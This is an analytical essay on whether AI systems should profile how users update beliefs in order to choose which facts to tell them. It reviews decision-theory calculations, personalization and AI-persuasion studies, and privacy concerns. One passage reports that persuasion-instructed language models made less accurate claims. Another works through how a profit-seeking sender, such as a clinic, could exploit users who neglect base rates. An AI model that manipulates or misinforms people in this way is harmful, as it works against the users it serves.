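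Fact A is worth nothing to the Bayesian, who already puts the probability at 7.5 percent. Fact B can help because, if the marker is present, the Bayesian's belief rises to 29 percent, and accepting treatment then has an expected payoff of 0.038. About 13 percent of people who test positive have the marker, so before the marker result is known, fact B is worth 0.13 × 0.038, or about 0.005.

For the user who neglects the base rate, fact A is worth 0.175 because it prevents a bad decision. Fact B is worth nothing, because this user would estimate a probability of 86 percent with the marker and 41 percent without it, and would accept treatment in both cases.

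| User | Belief after the test | Value of fact A | Value of fact B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (a = 1) | 7.5% | 0 | 0.005 |
| Neglects the base rate (a = 0.4) | 56% | 0.175 | 0 |

### The value of knowing the type

The two users need different facts, but that doesn't yet show that a profile is worth much. Without one, the system can still choose whichever single fact does the most good on average. The benefit of a profile is what it adds to that:

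value of knowing the type = average value of the best fact for each user − average value of the best single fact for all users

In symbols, if p(t) is the share of users of type t and V(f, t) is the value of fact f to that type,

value of knowing the type = Σ p(t) × max V(f, t) − max Σ p(t) × V(f, t)

where the sums run over types and each maximum is over facts. The result can't be negative, since a system that knows the types could always ignore them.

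Let q be the share of users who neglect the base rate. Telling everyone fact A yields 0.175 × q on average, and telling everyone fact B yields 0.005 × (1 − q). Fact A is the better single choice once q is above about 2.7 percent. If q is 20 percent, fact A yields 0.035, and choosing facts by a perfect profile of each user yields 0.039. The profile adds only 0.004 because it changes only what the Bayesians are told, and fact B helps them very little. For any q, the profile adds less than 0.005 over the better single fact.

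Health economists use the same calculation, with treatments in place of facts, to decide whether tailoring treatments to patients is worthwhile. Basu and Meltzer (2007) introduced it as the expected value of individualized care in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* applies it to glaucoma and concludes that the measure is most informative when it is close to zero. The measure also sets an upper limit on what a health service should spend on treating groups of patients differently. An upper limit is useful for a fact selector too, because a real profile would misclassify some users and add less than a perfect one.

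### How much depends on the assumptions?

Fact A won't correct every user who neglects the base rate. If it corrected only 24 percent of them (the success rate with natural frequencies in the meta-analysis described earlier), it would be worth 0.042 to them on average. Telling everyone fact A would then be best once about 10 percent of users neglected the base rate, instead of 2.7 percent. The true threshold is probably between the two, because the studies in the meta-analysis counted only exact answers as correct, and a user whose answer is wrong but close enough, such as 15 percent, still makes the right decision.

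Counts could also backfire. Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins (2014), in *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act*, describe an experiment on a drug that gives some patients a bad rash. Less numerate people thought the drug was riskier when they read that 10 of 100 patients get the rash than when they read that 10 percent do, while highly numerate people rated the risk the same either way. A less numerate user might therefore find the eight ill people in fact A more alarming than the percentages. But even if fact A had no effect, knowing the user's type would add no more than 0.005, the most that fact B can do for a Bayesian.

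The example also has only two types of user, whereas the weight a varies continuously. With b = 1, and a user who weighs the test and the marker together, the values are:

| Weight on the prior (a) | Decision after the test | Value of fact A | Value of fact B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Accepts | 0.175 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.69 | Accepts | 0.175 | 0.180 |
| 0.69 to 1.04 | Declines | 0 | 0.005 |
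| Above 1.04 | Declines | 0 | 0 |

Large differences in belief may not change which fact is best to tell. A user with a = 0.75 believes 20 percent after the test, almost three times the Bayesian answer, but declines treatment and needs the same fact as a Bayesian user. A precise estimate of a is therefore unnecessary unless the user is near one of the boundaries.

Someone with a = 0.65 benefits most from fact B, although they have made the same mistake as the user with a = 0.4. They believe 29 percent after the test, only just enough to accept treatment. If the marker is absent, their belief falls to 18 percent and they decline. If it is present, they accept, which is then the right decision. They end up choosing as well as a Bayesian would without ever learning how to read the test. (If a user updates on the test first and on the marker afterward, the boundary at 0.56 moves to 0.63, because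 the user discounts the prior twice.)

The experiments described earlier don't show which kind of user is typical. With the average weights from the study of gamblers and non-gamblers, a = 0.32 and b = 0.29, a user would put the probability at about 30 percent after the positive test and accept treatment. With the weights from the students who saw a grid of squares briefly, a = 0.76 and b = 0.35, a user would put it at about 6 percent and decline. The system doesn't need to know which kind is typical to choose between fact A and fact B for a mixture of the first two types, because fact A is better for any q above 2.7 percent.

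### When a profile adds more

Now suppose a milder treatment harms a healthy person by only 0.1 and benefits an ill person by 0.9. It is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 10 percent. The Bayesian still declines it after the test and the user with a = 0.4 still accepts, but the stakes for the two users are now almost equal. The second user loses only 0.025 by accepting, so fact A is worth 0.025 to that user. Fact B is worth 0.024 to the Bayesian, because the marker now raises the Bayesian's belief well above the 10 percent threshold.

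If half the users are of each type, telling everyone the same fact yields about 0.012, whichever fact the system chooses. A perfect profile doubles that to about 0.025. With the same mixture of users but the original threshold of 25 percent, the profile would add only a fifth as much. Users reason the same way in both cases, so a study of how people update can't by itself show whether a profile is worth building.

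If neither of two facts harms anyone, using profiles to choose between them for each user can at most double the total benefit of telling everyone the better fact. A user's benefit from the fact that suits them best is no more than the sum of their benefits from each fact separately. When these sums are added across all users, the better fact accounts for at least half of the total. With ten harmless facts, the best single fact accounts for at least a tenth, so the limit rises from double to tenfold.

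That limit does not apply if a fact can do harm, as the trade forecast did to the shopkeeper who overreacted. Suppose a fact produces a gain of 0.05 for half the users and a loss of 0.05 for the other half. The average gain is zero whether everyone is told or no one is, but a system that can distinguish the two types of user can tell only those who benefit.

A profile can be useful even if all users are perfect Bayesians, because they may know different facts. Suppose a system can tell each user one of two equally important drug warnings, and half of users know only the first and the other half know only the second. Without profiles, the system will tell half of them a warning they already know.

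### Less information for less numerate people

Research on hospital reports shows that one group can benefit much more than another without needing different treatment. In three experiments by Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (presented at a conference in 2006 and published in 2007), 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals. One experiment was the comparison of nurse-staffing figures described earlier.

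In one study, people saw either a short or a long report on three hospitals. According to Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, the short report gave five pieces of information about each hospital's cost and quality, while the long one gave nine, including some unrelated to quality. The short report left out the number of general care beds, for example. People understood the short report better and more often chose the higher-quality hospital. Peters and colleagues say in their 2014 review that the benefit was greatest among less numerate people.

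If more numerate people also choose better with the short report, or at least no worse, it is the best choice for everyone, and knowing a user's numeracy has no value. This is true even if the short report helps people with low numeracy scores more. A profile would be useful only if the ranking of the reports differed between groups, for example because some people needed a hospital with many beds and made better decisions with the longer report.

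The review describes a similar result for side effects. Both more and less numerate people overestimated the risks less often when they saw numbers than when they saw only words like "common" and "rare". Giving everyone the numbers was again better, although policymakers have doubted whether less numerate people can handle them.

Shorter reports don't always improve decisions. Zwijnenberg and colleagues showed 414 Dutch adults 3, 7, 11 or 15 pieces of information about three hospitals that offered hip and knee surgery. In each group, 97 to 99 percent chose the best hospital. People who saw seven pieces understood them slightly less well than people who saw three, but those who saw 11 or 15 did not do significantly worse.

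The choice in the Dutch study was easier because one hospital was at least as good as the others in every respect. In the American experiment, the best hospital was also the most expensive, so people had to weigh quality against cost. Dutch participants who were younger, better educated, more literate or more numerate understood the information better, but none of these traits was related to which hospital people chose. A system could therefore have predicted who would understand the information without improving anyone's decision.

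### Matching messages to decision style

An experiment on passwords provides stronger evidence for personalization. In *Nudge me right*, Peer, Egelman and colleagues (2020) tested nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing people's options or incentives. Two were much like facts. One was a meter showing how strong a password was, and the other showed how long a hacker would take to crack it.

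In Peer and colleagues' first study, 1,824 people chose a new password after being told their first one was too weak. The researchers looked for links between the effect of each nudge and people's numeracy, decision-making style, enjoyment of hard thinking and concern for the future. The crack-time message had a clear effect only on people with high numeracy scores. With so many combinations of nudge and trait, some links could have arisen by chance, so the researchers tested their predictions on 931 new people.

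The new participants received no nudge, a randomly chosen one, or the one predicted from the first study to work best for them. The median password in the personalized group would have taken about four times as long to crack as the median in the random group. This comparison is a good test of whether the predictions contain useful information, but random assignment is a weak alternative to a profile because a system without profiles would give everyone the single best nudge.

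Peer and colleagues had predicted that the crack-time message would be best for 85 percent of people, so they also compared the personalized group with the people in the random group who got that message. The personalized group again did better, averaging 14.22 against 12.61 on a logarithmic scale of strength (p = .02), but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 0.26 to 2.96.

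That comparison may still overstate the benefit, because the crack-time message seems to have performed poorly in the second study. People randomly assigned that message had a median strength of 12.06. Converting the reported numbers of guesses to the same scale gives medians of about 12.05 for people who got no nudge and 12.49 for the whole random group. The median for people who got the meter must therefore have been at least 12.49, which suggests that the meter was the better single nudge. Peer and colleagues reported no comparison between personalization and giving everyone the meter.

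In three studies of privacy nudges summarized by The Living Library, however, none of the decision-making or personality traits measured reliably predicted how a nudge would change what people disclosed. So although the password result shows that matching can work, it is weak evidence that matching would work for another kind of decision.

### Personalized persuasion by AI

Much larger experiments have measured how much personalization helps AI systems persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave some models information about the user, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. In some versions, they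 also trained the model, or a second model that chose among its replies, on data that included age, gender and party.

Adapting the conversation to each person increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and by less than one point with every method. The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence with everyone added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. This was about five times the gain from personalization.

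An honest system would not achieve all of that larger gain, because the instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 percent with other instructions.

Users may still differ from one another even though personalization had a small effect. In every version, the model could read the user's replies and answer their objections, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured only what information collected beforehand added to an ordinary conversation. A health app that shows two sentences can't adapt this way, so it might gain more from a profile. The researchers also didn't measure numeracy or cognitive reflection, and the information they used may poorly predict how people update their beliefs.

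Results from other studies are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 has outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But a comparison with human debaters can't show how much the information helped. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

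Knowing more about a person may not help much in choosing a fact. Tappin and others studied political messages and found that targeting people by one attribute was as effective as targeting them by several, according to MIT News.

People's impressions of a personalized system are also a poor measure of its value. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some of the models could draw on earlier conversations, and others on a summary of a long questionnaire about the user. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how useful and competent people thought the model was. The experiment didn't test whether the advice led to better decisions, so a personalized model could have helped people without their noticing.

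None of these experiments gave people different true facts based on how they update their beliefs and then measured the quality of their decisions. The persuasion studies measured how far people moved toward a position chosen in advance. That movement is useful to a campaign but may not benefit the user.

### The same calculation for a persuader

To work out which fact best serves a persuader, one only has to replace the user's payoff with the persuader's. de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who decides what information another person, the receiver, will get. The receiver acts on their own belief, however mistaken, while the sender knows the correct probabilities:

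sender's expected payoff = Σ correct probability of each state × sender's payoff in that state from the receiver's action

If the sender cares only about the receiver's welfare, this is the calculation behind the table of facts A and B. One example is a doctor who wants the best for a patient but knows the patient reacts too little to bad news. Another is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible from a judge who neglects base rates. Both have to predict how the other person will update, and they can use the same mathematics to do it.

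Their method covers any updating rule that turns the correct posterior into the receiver's own by a formula that depends only on the prior. The rule with weights a and b qualifies:

receiver's odds = (prior odds)^(a − b) × (correct posterior odds)^b

For the user with a = 0.4 and b = 1, this means multiplying the correct odds by 99^0.6, or about 16. The sender can therefore work out what the correct posterior must be for the receiver to act, then look for information that produces it as often as possible.

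Suppose a clinic earns the same fee for every treatment and can design the screening test for people who have not yet been screened. It makes the test positive for everyone who is ill and for as many healthy people as it can while still persuading those who test positive to accept treatment. With the original threshold, a Bayesian will accept only if at least a quarter of the people who test positive are ill, so the test can be positive for at most 4 people in 100. Users with a = 0.4 will accept even if only about 2 percent of the people who test positive are ill, so the clinic can treat about 48 in 100 without telling anyone anything false.

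In this example, neglecting the base rate makes people easier to exploit, but mistakes don't always help the sender. A receiver who never updates is the hardest to persuade. de Clippel and Zhang also describe a market in which customers who are biased against a product can do better on average than customers who judge it correctly.

In a version of the prosecutor's problem, Kobayashi proves that giving information in two steps instead of one can help the sender only when the judge's a is below 1.

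The method also works when the sender can only assign probabilities to the receiver's possible types. It then gives the single policy that is best for the sender across all receivers. A profile's value to the sender is the extra payoff they could get by knowing each receiver's type instead of using this policy. That can be very different from the profile's value to the user.

Suppose the clinic now has to use the original test and can tell users either fact B or nothing. Its users are Bayesians and people with a = 0.65. Fact B is the best choice for both types, so a system that serves the users can tell everyone and doesn't need a profile. The clinic wants to tell only the Bayesians, because the 13 percent of them who have the marker will then accept treatment. Users with a = 0.65 would accept treatment if told nothing, but 87 percent of them would decline if told fact B.

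If 13 percent of the clinic's users have a = 0.65, telling everyone fact B gains the clinic as many treatments as it loses. With a perfect profile, the clinic could tell fact B only to the Bayesians and sell about 11 extra treatments per 100 users, earning a fee on each. The clinic would profit from this profile even though it would not help a system serving these users, which is one reason to ask who else might obtain it.

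## How well could a system predict one person's updating?

The clinic's extra profit depended on a perfect profile, which no system could have. A real system would have to build its profile from test scores, the user's past reactions to facts, or guesses based on what the user types.

### From a correlation to a prediction

A link between two traits can be almost certainly real in a group and still be nearly useless for predicting one person. In the first study by Tappin and colleagues, for example, CRT score correlated with closeness to the Bayesian benchmark at tau = 0.20. With 492 people, chance alone would produce a link this strong less than once in a thousand studies. Testing a hundred times as many people would shrink the margin of error to a tenth without making the link any stronger.

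Suppose a system predicts that everyone with an above-median score will be more accurate than the median person, and everyone else less accurate. We can calculate the share of correct predictions if score and accuracy are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and one rises steadily with the other). We can write a person's score as u and their accuracy as r × u + √(1 − r²) × v, where u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve, and r is the ordinary correlation between score and accuracy.

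On a graph of v against u, people form a round cloud. One line through its center separates high scores from low ones, and another separates accurate people from inaccurate ones. The system is wrong about the people in two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge has an angle of arccos r, so together they contain arccos(r)/π of all people, which leaves

share classified correctly = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

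Tau is the share of pairs of people in which the higher scorer is more accurate, minus the share in which the higher scorer is less accurate. The differences between two randomly chosen people are also jointly normal, with the same r, so the higher scorer is more accurate with the same probability, P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Tau is then P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1, and so

share classified correctly = 1/2 + tau/2

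A tau of 0.20 therefore means the system would be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With the tau of 0.06 on their ratio measure, it would be right 53 percent of the time.

If users fall into two equally common types, and each type needs a different fact that is worth g to it and nothing to the other type, tau also equals the share of the possible benefit from profiling that the system would achieve. Telling everyone the same fact yields g/2 per user on average. Choosing facts with a perfect profile yields g, and choosing them with a profile that is right with probability P yields P × g. The imperfect profile therefore adds (P − 1/2) × g out of a possible g/2, which is a share of 2P − 1, or tau.

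| Correlation (r) | Tau | Classified correctly | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 53% | 6% |
| 0.31 | 0.20 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 80% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% | 80% |

In the example of the milder treatment, where the stakes were almost equal, a perfect profile raised the average benefit from about 0.012 to 0.025. A profile that was right 60 percent of the time would raise it only to about 0.015.

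When the stakes are unequal, acting on such a profile can do harm. With the original treatment and 20 percent of users neglecting the base rate, telling everyone fact A gave an average benefit of 0.035. If a system identified each type correctly 60 percent of the time and chose facts accordingly, the average benefit would fall to about 0.023. A user it classified as Bayesian would still have a 14 percent chance of neglecting the base rate, and fact B is the better choice only when that chance is below 2.7 percent, so the system should ignore the profile and tell everyone fact A.

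### What the calculation leaves out

The formula requires the link between scores and accuracy to be similar across the whole range. If only the lowest scorers updated badly, a system could identify them better than the formula implies but could predict almost nothing about how everyone else updates. Accuracy need not follow a bell curve, because stretching the scale leaves medians and rankings unchanged.

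Extreme scores are also more informative than scores near the middle. With a correlation of 0.31, someone who scores 1.5 standard deviations above average has about a 69 percent chance of being more accurate than the median person. For someone just above the median, the chance is barely over 50 percent. Because a seven-question test has only eight possible scores, many people will share the median score, and the system can't place them in either half.

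A bigger problem for fact selection is that Tappin and colleagues averaged each person's errors over 16 statements. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so a reaction to one fact would be harder to predict. Their measure also doesn't distinguish updating too much from updating too little. To choose between facts A and B, a system must predict whether the user will overestimate or underestimate the risk, which it can't do from the size of the user's typical error alone.

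### How reliable are the tests?

Some of the prediction error comes from the tests themselves. Psychologists measure a test's internal consistency by how strongly the answers to its questions correlate, usually on a scale where 1 means the score contains no random error. Tappin and colleagues report internal consistencies of 0.79 and 0.76 for the seven-question CRT in their two studies.

Random error in a test weakens its correlation with other measures. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.31 by the square root of the test's reliability, 0.79, gives 0.35, the correlation expected from a reflection test without random error. This would raise the share of people classified correctly from 60 to about 61 percent. A more reliable test would therefore barely improve prediction, because reflection itself is only weakly linked to updating.

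The measure of updating also contains random error. If half the variation in people's average errors were due to chance, the correlation between true reflection and long-run accuracy would be about 0.49. Predictions based on true reflection would then place only 66 percent of people in the correct half for accuracy.

People's CRT scores are fairly stable over time. Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018), in *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*, combined 11 online studies and found a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last scores of 3,302 people who had taken the test more than once. Tappin and colleagues cite estimates from 0.75 to 0.81. By the formula above, even a correlation of 0.81 means that about one person in five would move between the top and bottom halves of scores if they took the test again.

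A stable ranking doesn't rule out practice effects, because everyone's score could rise together. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019) reports that how long people had belonged to a paid research panel affected their answers to the bat-and-ball problem and problems that resembled it. A system would have trouble distinguishing a reflective user from one who had seen the answer before.

Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Behavioural Reflection Test* that this problem extends to newer questions. They gave 473 British and American adults a four-question version of the CRT designed to need little arithmetic. Between 40 and 74 percent of participants had seen each question before. The test's internal consistency was only 0.24, compared with the 0.51 its designers originally reported. Between 5 and 32 percent of people had seen each of four replacement questions, which had an internal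 consistency of 0.54.

Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that familiarity caused the decline, but their evidence is mixed, because adjusting scores for familiarity left the correlation with the new questions unchanged at 0.26. At that correlation, the two tests, both meant to measure reflection, would place a person in the same half of the scores only about 58 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement probably comes from random error, since each test has only four questions.

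In their proposed replacement, people write what they would do in two situations, and why. In one, they have paid a nonrefundable deposit at a restaurant that professional critics recommend, and then a friend forwards them alarming customer reviews of it. In the other, their doctor has prescribed a medicine that a popular health influencer warns against. A language model then classifies their decisions and reasons.

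People who did better on the four new questions were more likely to keep the booking for reasons that were fair and based on good evidence. Each extra correct answer multiplied the odds by 1.58, so someone with all four right had about six times the odds of someone with none. This kind of test has the advantage of having no set answer to memorize, but it takes a median of 12 minutes, and Weatherhead and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts belief updating.

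The scoring also depends on what Weatherhead and colleagues count as reflective. One of their main measures gave credit for accepting the doctor's prescription, but 45 percent of people chose to wait and investigate, which the researchers acknowledge can be just as sensible.

### Watching people update

A system could skip the test and observe how a user responds to information. For the card game, Augenblick and colleagues compare CRT scores with the variability of people's answers, using regressions that predict how much weight a participant gives each signal. The first regression uses the strength of the signal, the round and the participant's own average weight, and it accounts for 23% of the variation (R² = 0.23).

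R² stays at 0.23 when the regression lets the effect of signal strength depend on a person's CRT score. It reaches 0.29 when that effect depends instead on how much the person's answers vary. This comparison somewhat favors variability. The regressions already include each person's average weight, so R² doesn't reflect how well the CRT predicts that average. Part of variability's advantage also arises because it is calculated from the same answers that the regression predicts.

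A stricter test is to predict answers that were not used to build the model. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) did this with 377 American adults in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for data-generating process, or whatever produces the information). For each of 160 photographs of faces, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of first and second answers.

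The AI was right 76 percent of the time and participants' first answers were right 62 percent of the time, but people left their answers unchanged in 79 percent of rounds. About one in twelve participants never changed an answer. Half the participants learned how accurate the AI was, but this made little difference to how they updated.

People moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident belief. The classification "over 21" raised first answers of 10 percent or less from an average of 2.5 percent to 32 percent, but raised first answers only slightly below 50 percent by about 8 points.

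The weighted form of Bayes' rule can't easily reproduce this. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, "over 21" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.75, and Bayes' rule would raise 2.5 percent only to about 7. With full weight on the prior, the average moves imply a b of about 2.9 for the confident answers and 0.3 for the uncertain ones. A system that estimated b from one kind of answer would be badly wrong about the other. (Some of the confident answers may have been hasty, since people typically took only four seconds to give them.)

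Kovach and colleagues compared four rules. The first is the weighted form of Bayes' rule with an extra pull toward "over" or "under". The second moves a belief a fixed share of the way toward a target that depends on the AI's classification. The other two use a threshold. If the first answer already agrees with the AI strongly enough, it stays the same, and otherwise it moves part of the way to the threshold. One of these rules fixes the threshold at 50 percent, and the other estimates it from the data.

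With the values fitted to the whole group, for example, the estimated threshold after "over 21" is 68 percent, and people below it move 41 percent of the way there. Someone who starts at 20 percent moves to about 40 percent, while someone who starts at 75 percent doesn't move.

The researchers fitted each rule to 70 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. They did this once with the same values for everyone and once with separate values for each person. The table gives the average squared error, with beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1:

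| Rule | Values to estimate | Error, same values for everyone | Error, values fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Bayes' rule with a pull | 3 | 0.0402 | 0.0256 |
| Fixed share toward a target | 4 | 0.0336 | 0.0159 |
| Threshold at 50% | 1 | 0.0336 | 0.0221 |
| Estimated thresholds | 3 | 0.0330 | 0.0158 |

Fitting the best rule to each person cut its squared error by about half, and the typical miss fell from about 18 to 13 percentage points. A better formula for the whole group could not have achieved much of this, because the rule with estimated thresholds already captured about 95 percent of what could be predicted across the group from the first answer and the AI's classification. This is the clearest evidence that knowing how an individual updates can improve predictions.

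The weighted form of Bayes' rule did worst on average, but it isn't clear that the threshold rules did better because of their thresholds. The rule with a target has no threshold and predicted individuals about as well as the best threshold rule. Both allow larger moves when the AI contradicts a confident belief. The weighted form of Bayes' rule still predicted 38 percent of participants better than the estimated-threshold rule did. Its median error per person was 0.0119, not far above the other rule's 0.0098, so its poor average comes mainly from large errors about a minority of people.

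A system would therefore have to work out both which rule a person follows and what values to put in it. Kovach and colleagues had about 112 answers per person for this, all from one 40-minute session about one subject. They randomly selected the answers to predict from that same session. They didn't test whether the values would hold a month later or for facts about medicines.

Simple questions about trust gave some of the same information. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 moved about 10 percentage points more of the distance to the threshold. People who were more confident in their first answers moved less. Gender and age had no clear effect. The researchers asked about trust only after the experiment, so some people may have based their rating on how often they had followed the AI.

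### Differences that a and b can't represent

People also differ in how they combine sources. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, showed 78 American adults 60 claims, each with posts from four social-media users. For some claims, all four users agreed and cited different sources, and for others they agreed but cited the same source. For the rest, two users supported the claim and two opposed it. Participants rated their agreement with each claim before and after reading the posts.

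All but three participants moved more when the four users agreed than when they were split. A system could rely on this tendency without a profile of each person. Participants differed much more in whether it mattered that the sources were independent. Twenty-two percent moved more when the users had different sources, 8 percent moved more when the users shared a source, and the other 70 percent showed no clear difference.

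On average, different sources moved people only 2 points further than a shared source. Among those who preferred different sources, the typical difference was 9 points, and among those who preferred a shared source it was 9 points in the other direction. A system that relied on the average would predict that independence hardly matters, which would be wrong for nearly a third of people. Preferring a shared source can be reasonable, since a source that convinces four people may be a good one.

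These preferences were somewhat stable. Participants completed the experiment on two days, and the correlation between the days was 0.57 among the 23 people who had shown a preference. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The 0.57 estimate is probably also too high, because Alister and colleagues selected these people using their answers from both days.

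Age, education, politics and social-media use did not reliably predict whether a person would be more impressed by a second study or by a second person citing the first one, though the researchers hadn't designed their study to test this. A system would probably have to watch a user react to many claims to learn which that user prefers.

### What could a chatbot learn from conversation?

A chatbot rarely has a user's probability estimates from before and after they read a fact, but it does have the user's messages. In *ProfiLLM*, David, Meidan and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses people's requests for technical help to estimate how much they know about computers. A language model assigns each message to one or more of 23 topics and rates the user's knowledge of those topics from 1 to 5. Someone who asks how to decrypt ".locky" files after a ransomware attack might get a 5 for knowledge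 of malware, while someone who writes that their PC wants money to free their locked files might get a 2.

The system starts every user at 3 and averages in a rating from each new message, giving later messages less influence. In the researchers' tuning sample of 30 users, the average error fell from 1.14 points to about 0.5 after one message on a topic, then rose to about 0.7 after the second. Across all users, the first message reduced the error by about 30 percent on average. The error settled between 0.3 and 0.65 points, depending on the field.

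The improvement came from novices, whose error fell by 65 percent after one message, and advanced users, whose error fell by 55 percent. The error for intermediate users rose by 75 percent, because the initial guess of 3 was closer for them than the estimate based on what they wrote. A system that started using this profile to choose facts after one message would have done worse for intermediate users than a system with no profile.

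Almost all of these users were simulated. A language model played each one from a description of the person's knowledge, with instructions to write accordingly. Another model removed conversations that didn't match the description well enough. Both steps make it easier to guess a user's knowledge from their writing than it would be with real people. David and colleagues also tested five human users and found a similar pattern of errors, but all five were graduate engineering students with the same computer problem.

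Even so, technical knowledge is a promising trait to infer from conversation because it affects the words people use. Numeracy and reflection may leave fewer traces. Weatherhead and colleagues provide some evidence about reflection from the types of words in participants' written answers. People who did better on the four new questions used more words about risk and negative emotion, and fewer auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have".

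These links were weak. Auxiliary verbs, the most predictive type of word, accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in scores, so a system that used them to sort people into high and low scorers would be right about 56 percent of the time. If auxiliary verbs are related to updating only through reflection, the two correlations multiply (0.18 × 0.31), and the system would be right only about 52 percent of the time when predicting who updates accurately. Allowing for random error in both reflection tests raises this to about 53 percent.

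Which words indicate reflection may also depend on the setting. Weatherhead and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts by Mosleh and colleagues in which more reflective people used more words about insight and morality. Neither type of word was related to reflection in the answers about the restaurant and the medicine.

Like the model that classified those answers, a language model could assess a person's reasoning rather than just count words. But the researchers wrote both situations to make people weigh good sources against bad ones and explain their choice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together gives it much less evidence of how they reason.

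## What privacy does such a profile cost?

Even a poor guess about how someone reasons becomes personal information once a system stores it. A profile for choosing facts would have several kinds of entry, and each could interest outsiders:

| Entry | What the system does with it | Who else might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of numeracy | Decides between counts, percentages and a plain conclusion | An employer comparing applicants |
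| Estimate of cognitive reflection | Guesses whether the user will question a tempting answer | A seller looking for people who decide quickly |
| Beliefs and facts the user already knows | Leaves out old news and estimates the prior | A political campaign |
| Typical errors, such as a low weight on the prior | Predicts how far a fact will move the user | Anyone who profits when the user misjudges a risk |

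Some entries could reveal more about a user than is obvious from their names. For example, a low weight on the prior was weakly linked to delusion-like beliefs in the bead experiments, and a company that bought the profiles could act on even a weak link like this.

An estimate of ability also differs from a stated preference. A user who chooses "simple explanations" in a settings menu knows what they have disclosed and can change it. The choice is weak evidence of their ability, since a statistician in a hurry might choose the same setting. When the system infers a user's numeracy, the user may never see the estimate, and can't correct an error just by claiming to be good with numbers. Outsiders also have more use for an ability estimate than for a preference. An employer may want to know whether an applicant can read a sales table, and an insurer could use the estimate to guess which customers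 won't notice a bad deal.

### How do people react to inferences about them?

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a chatbot remembers users telling it and what it infers beyond that. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager. The chatbot could remember the request, and could also infer that she feels pressure to work while ill.

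The researchers built a tool that draws such inferences from a person's ChatGPT history, and 18 regular users in the United States tried it on their own chats. Each rated 12 inferences, except one who rated 11. Participants chose half of these, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive.

Most people were more curious than upset. Average comfort was about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, although 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort with intrusive inferences averaged 3.2 when people found them unsurprising and 1.7 when they found them surprising. A numeracy estimate could easily be both intrusive and surprising, because someone who asks about a blood test has little reason to expect a judgment of their arithmetic.

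Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act on the person's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each question paired one recipient with one use, so the study can't show which of the two mattered more. People who use AI heavily and are willing to upload their chats to a research tool may also worry less than most people about inferences drawn from them. Reactions to inferences about psychological traits, the category closest to numeracy and reflection, showed no consistent pattern. But some participants feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition or trouble managing time.

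Participants rated 77 percent of the inferences as accurate, but they didn't always want the system to know them. They saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. Other inferences were wrong. For example, the tool took one person's brainstorming for a course as a sign of a personal interest in acting. A numeracy profile could be wrong in the same way. A parent who asks for an explanation of fractions that a ten-year-old could follow may seem not to understand fractions.

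Participants wanted to correct such mistakes and to limit who could use the accurate inferences. Some wanted inferences to expire when the task that produced them ended, or wanted the platform to ask before sharing anything. Monteiro and colleagues propose showing users the messages behind each inference and letting them accept or reject it before the system uses it. That would help the parent, but a user who rejected an accurate estimate of low numeracy might get less helpful facts.

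### Can users keep their ability to themselves?

People could try to avoid giving the system evidence, but they are not good at knowing what counts as evidence. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short synthetic online comments. A language model could infer one personal attribute from each comment, such as the writer's age, income or occupation. Participants judged how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes.

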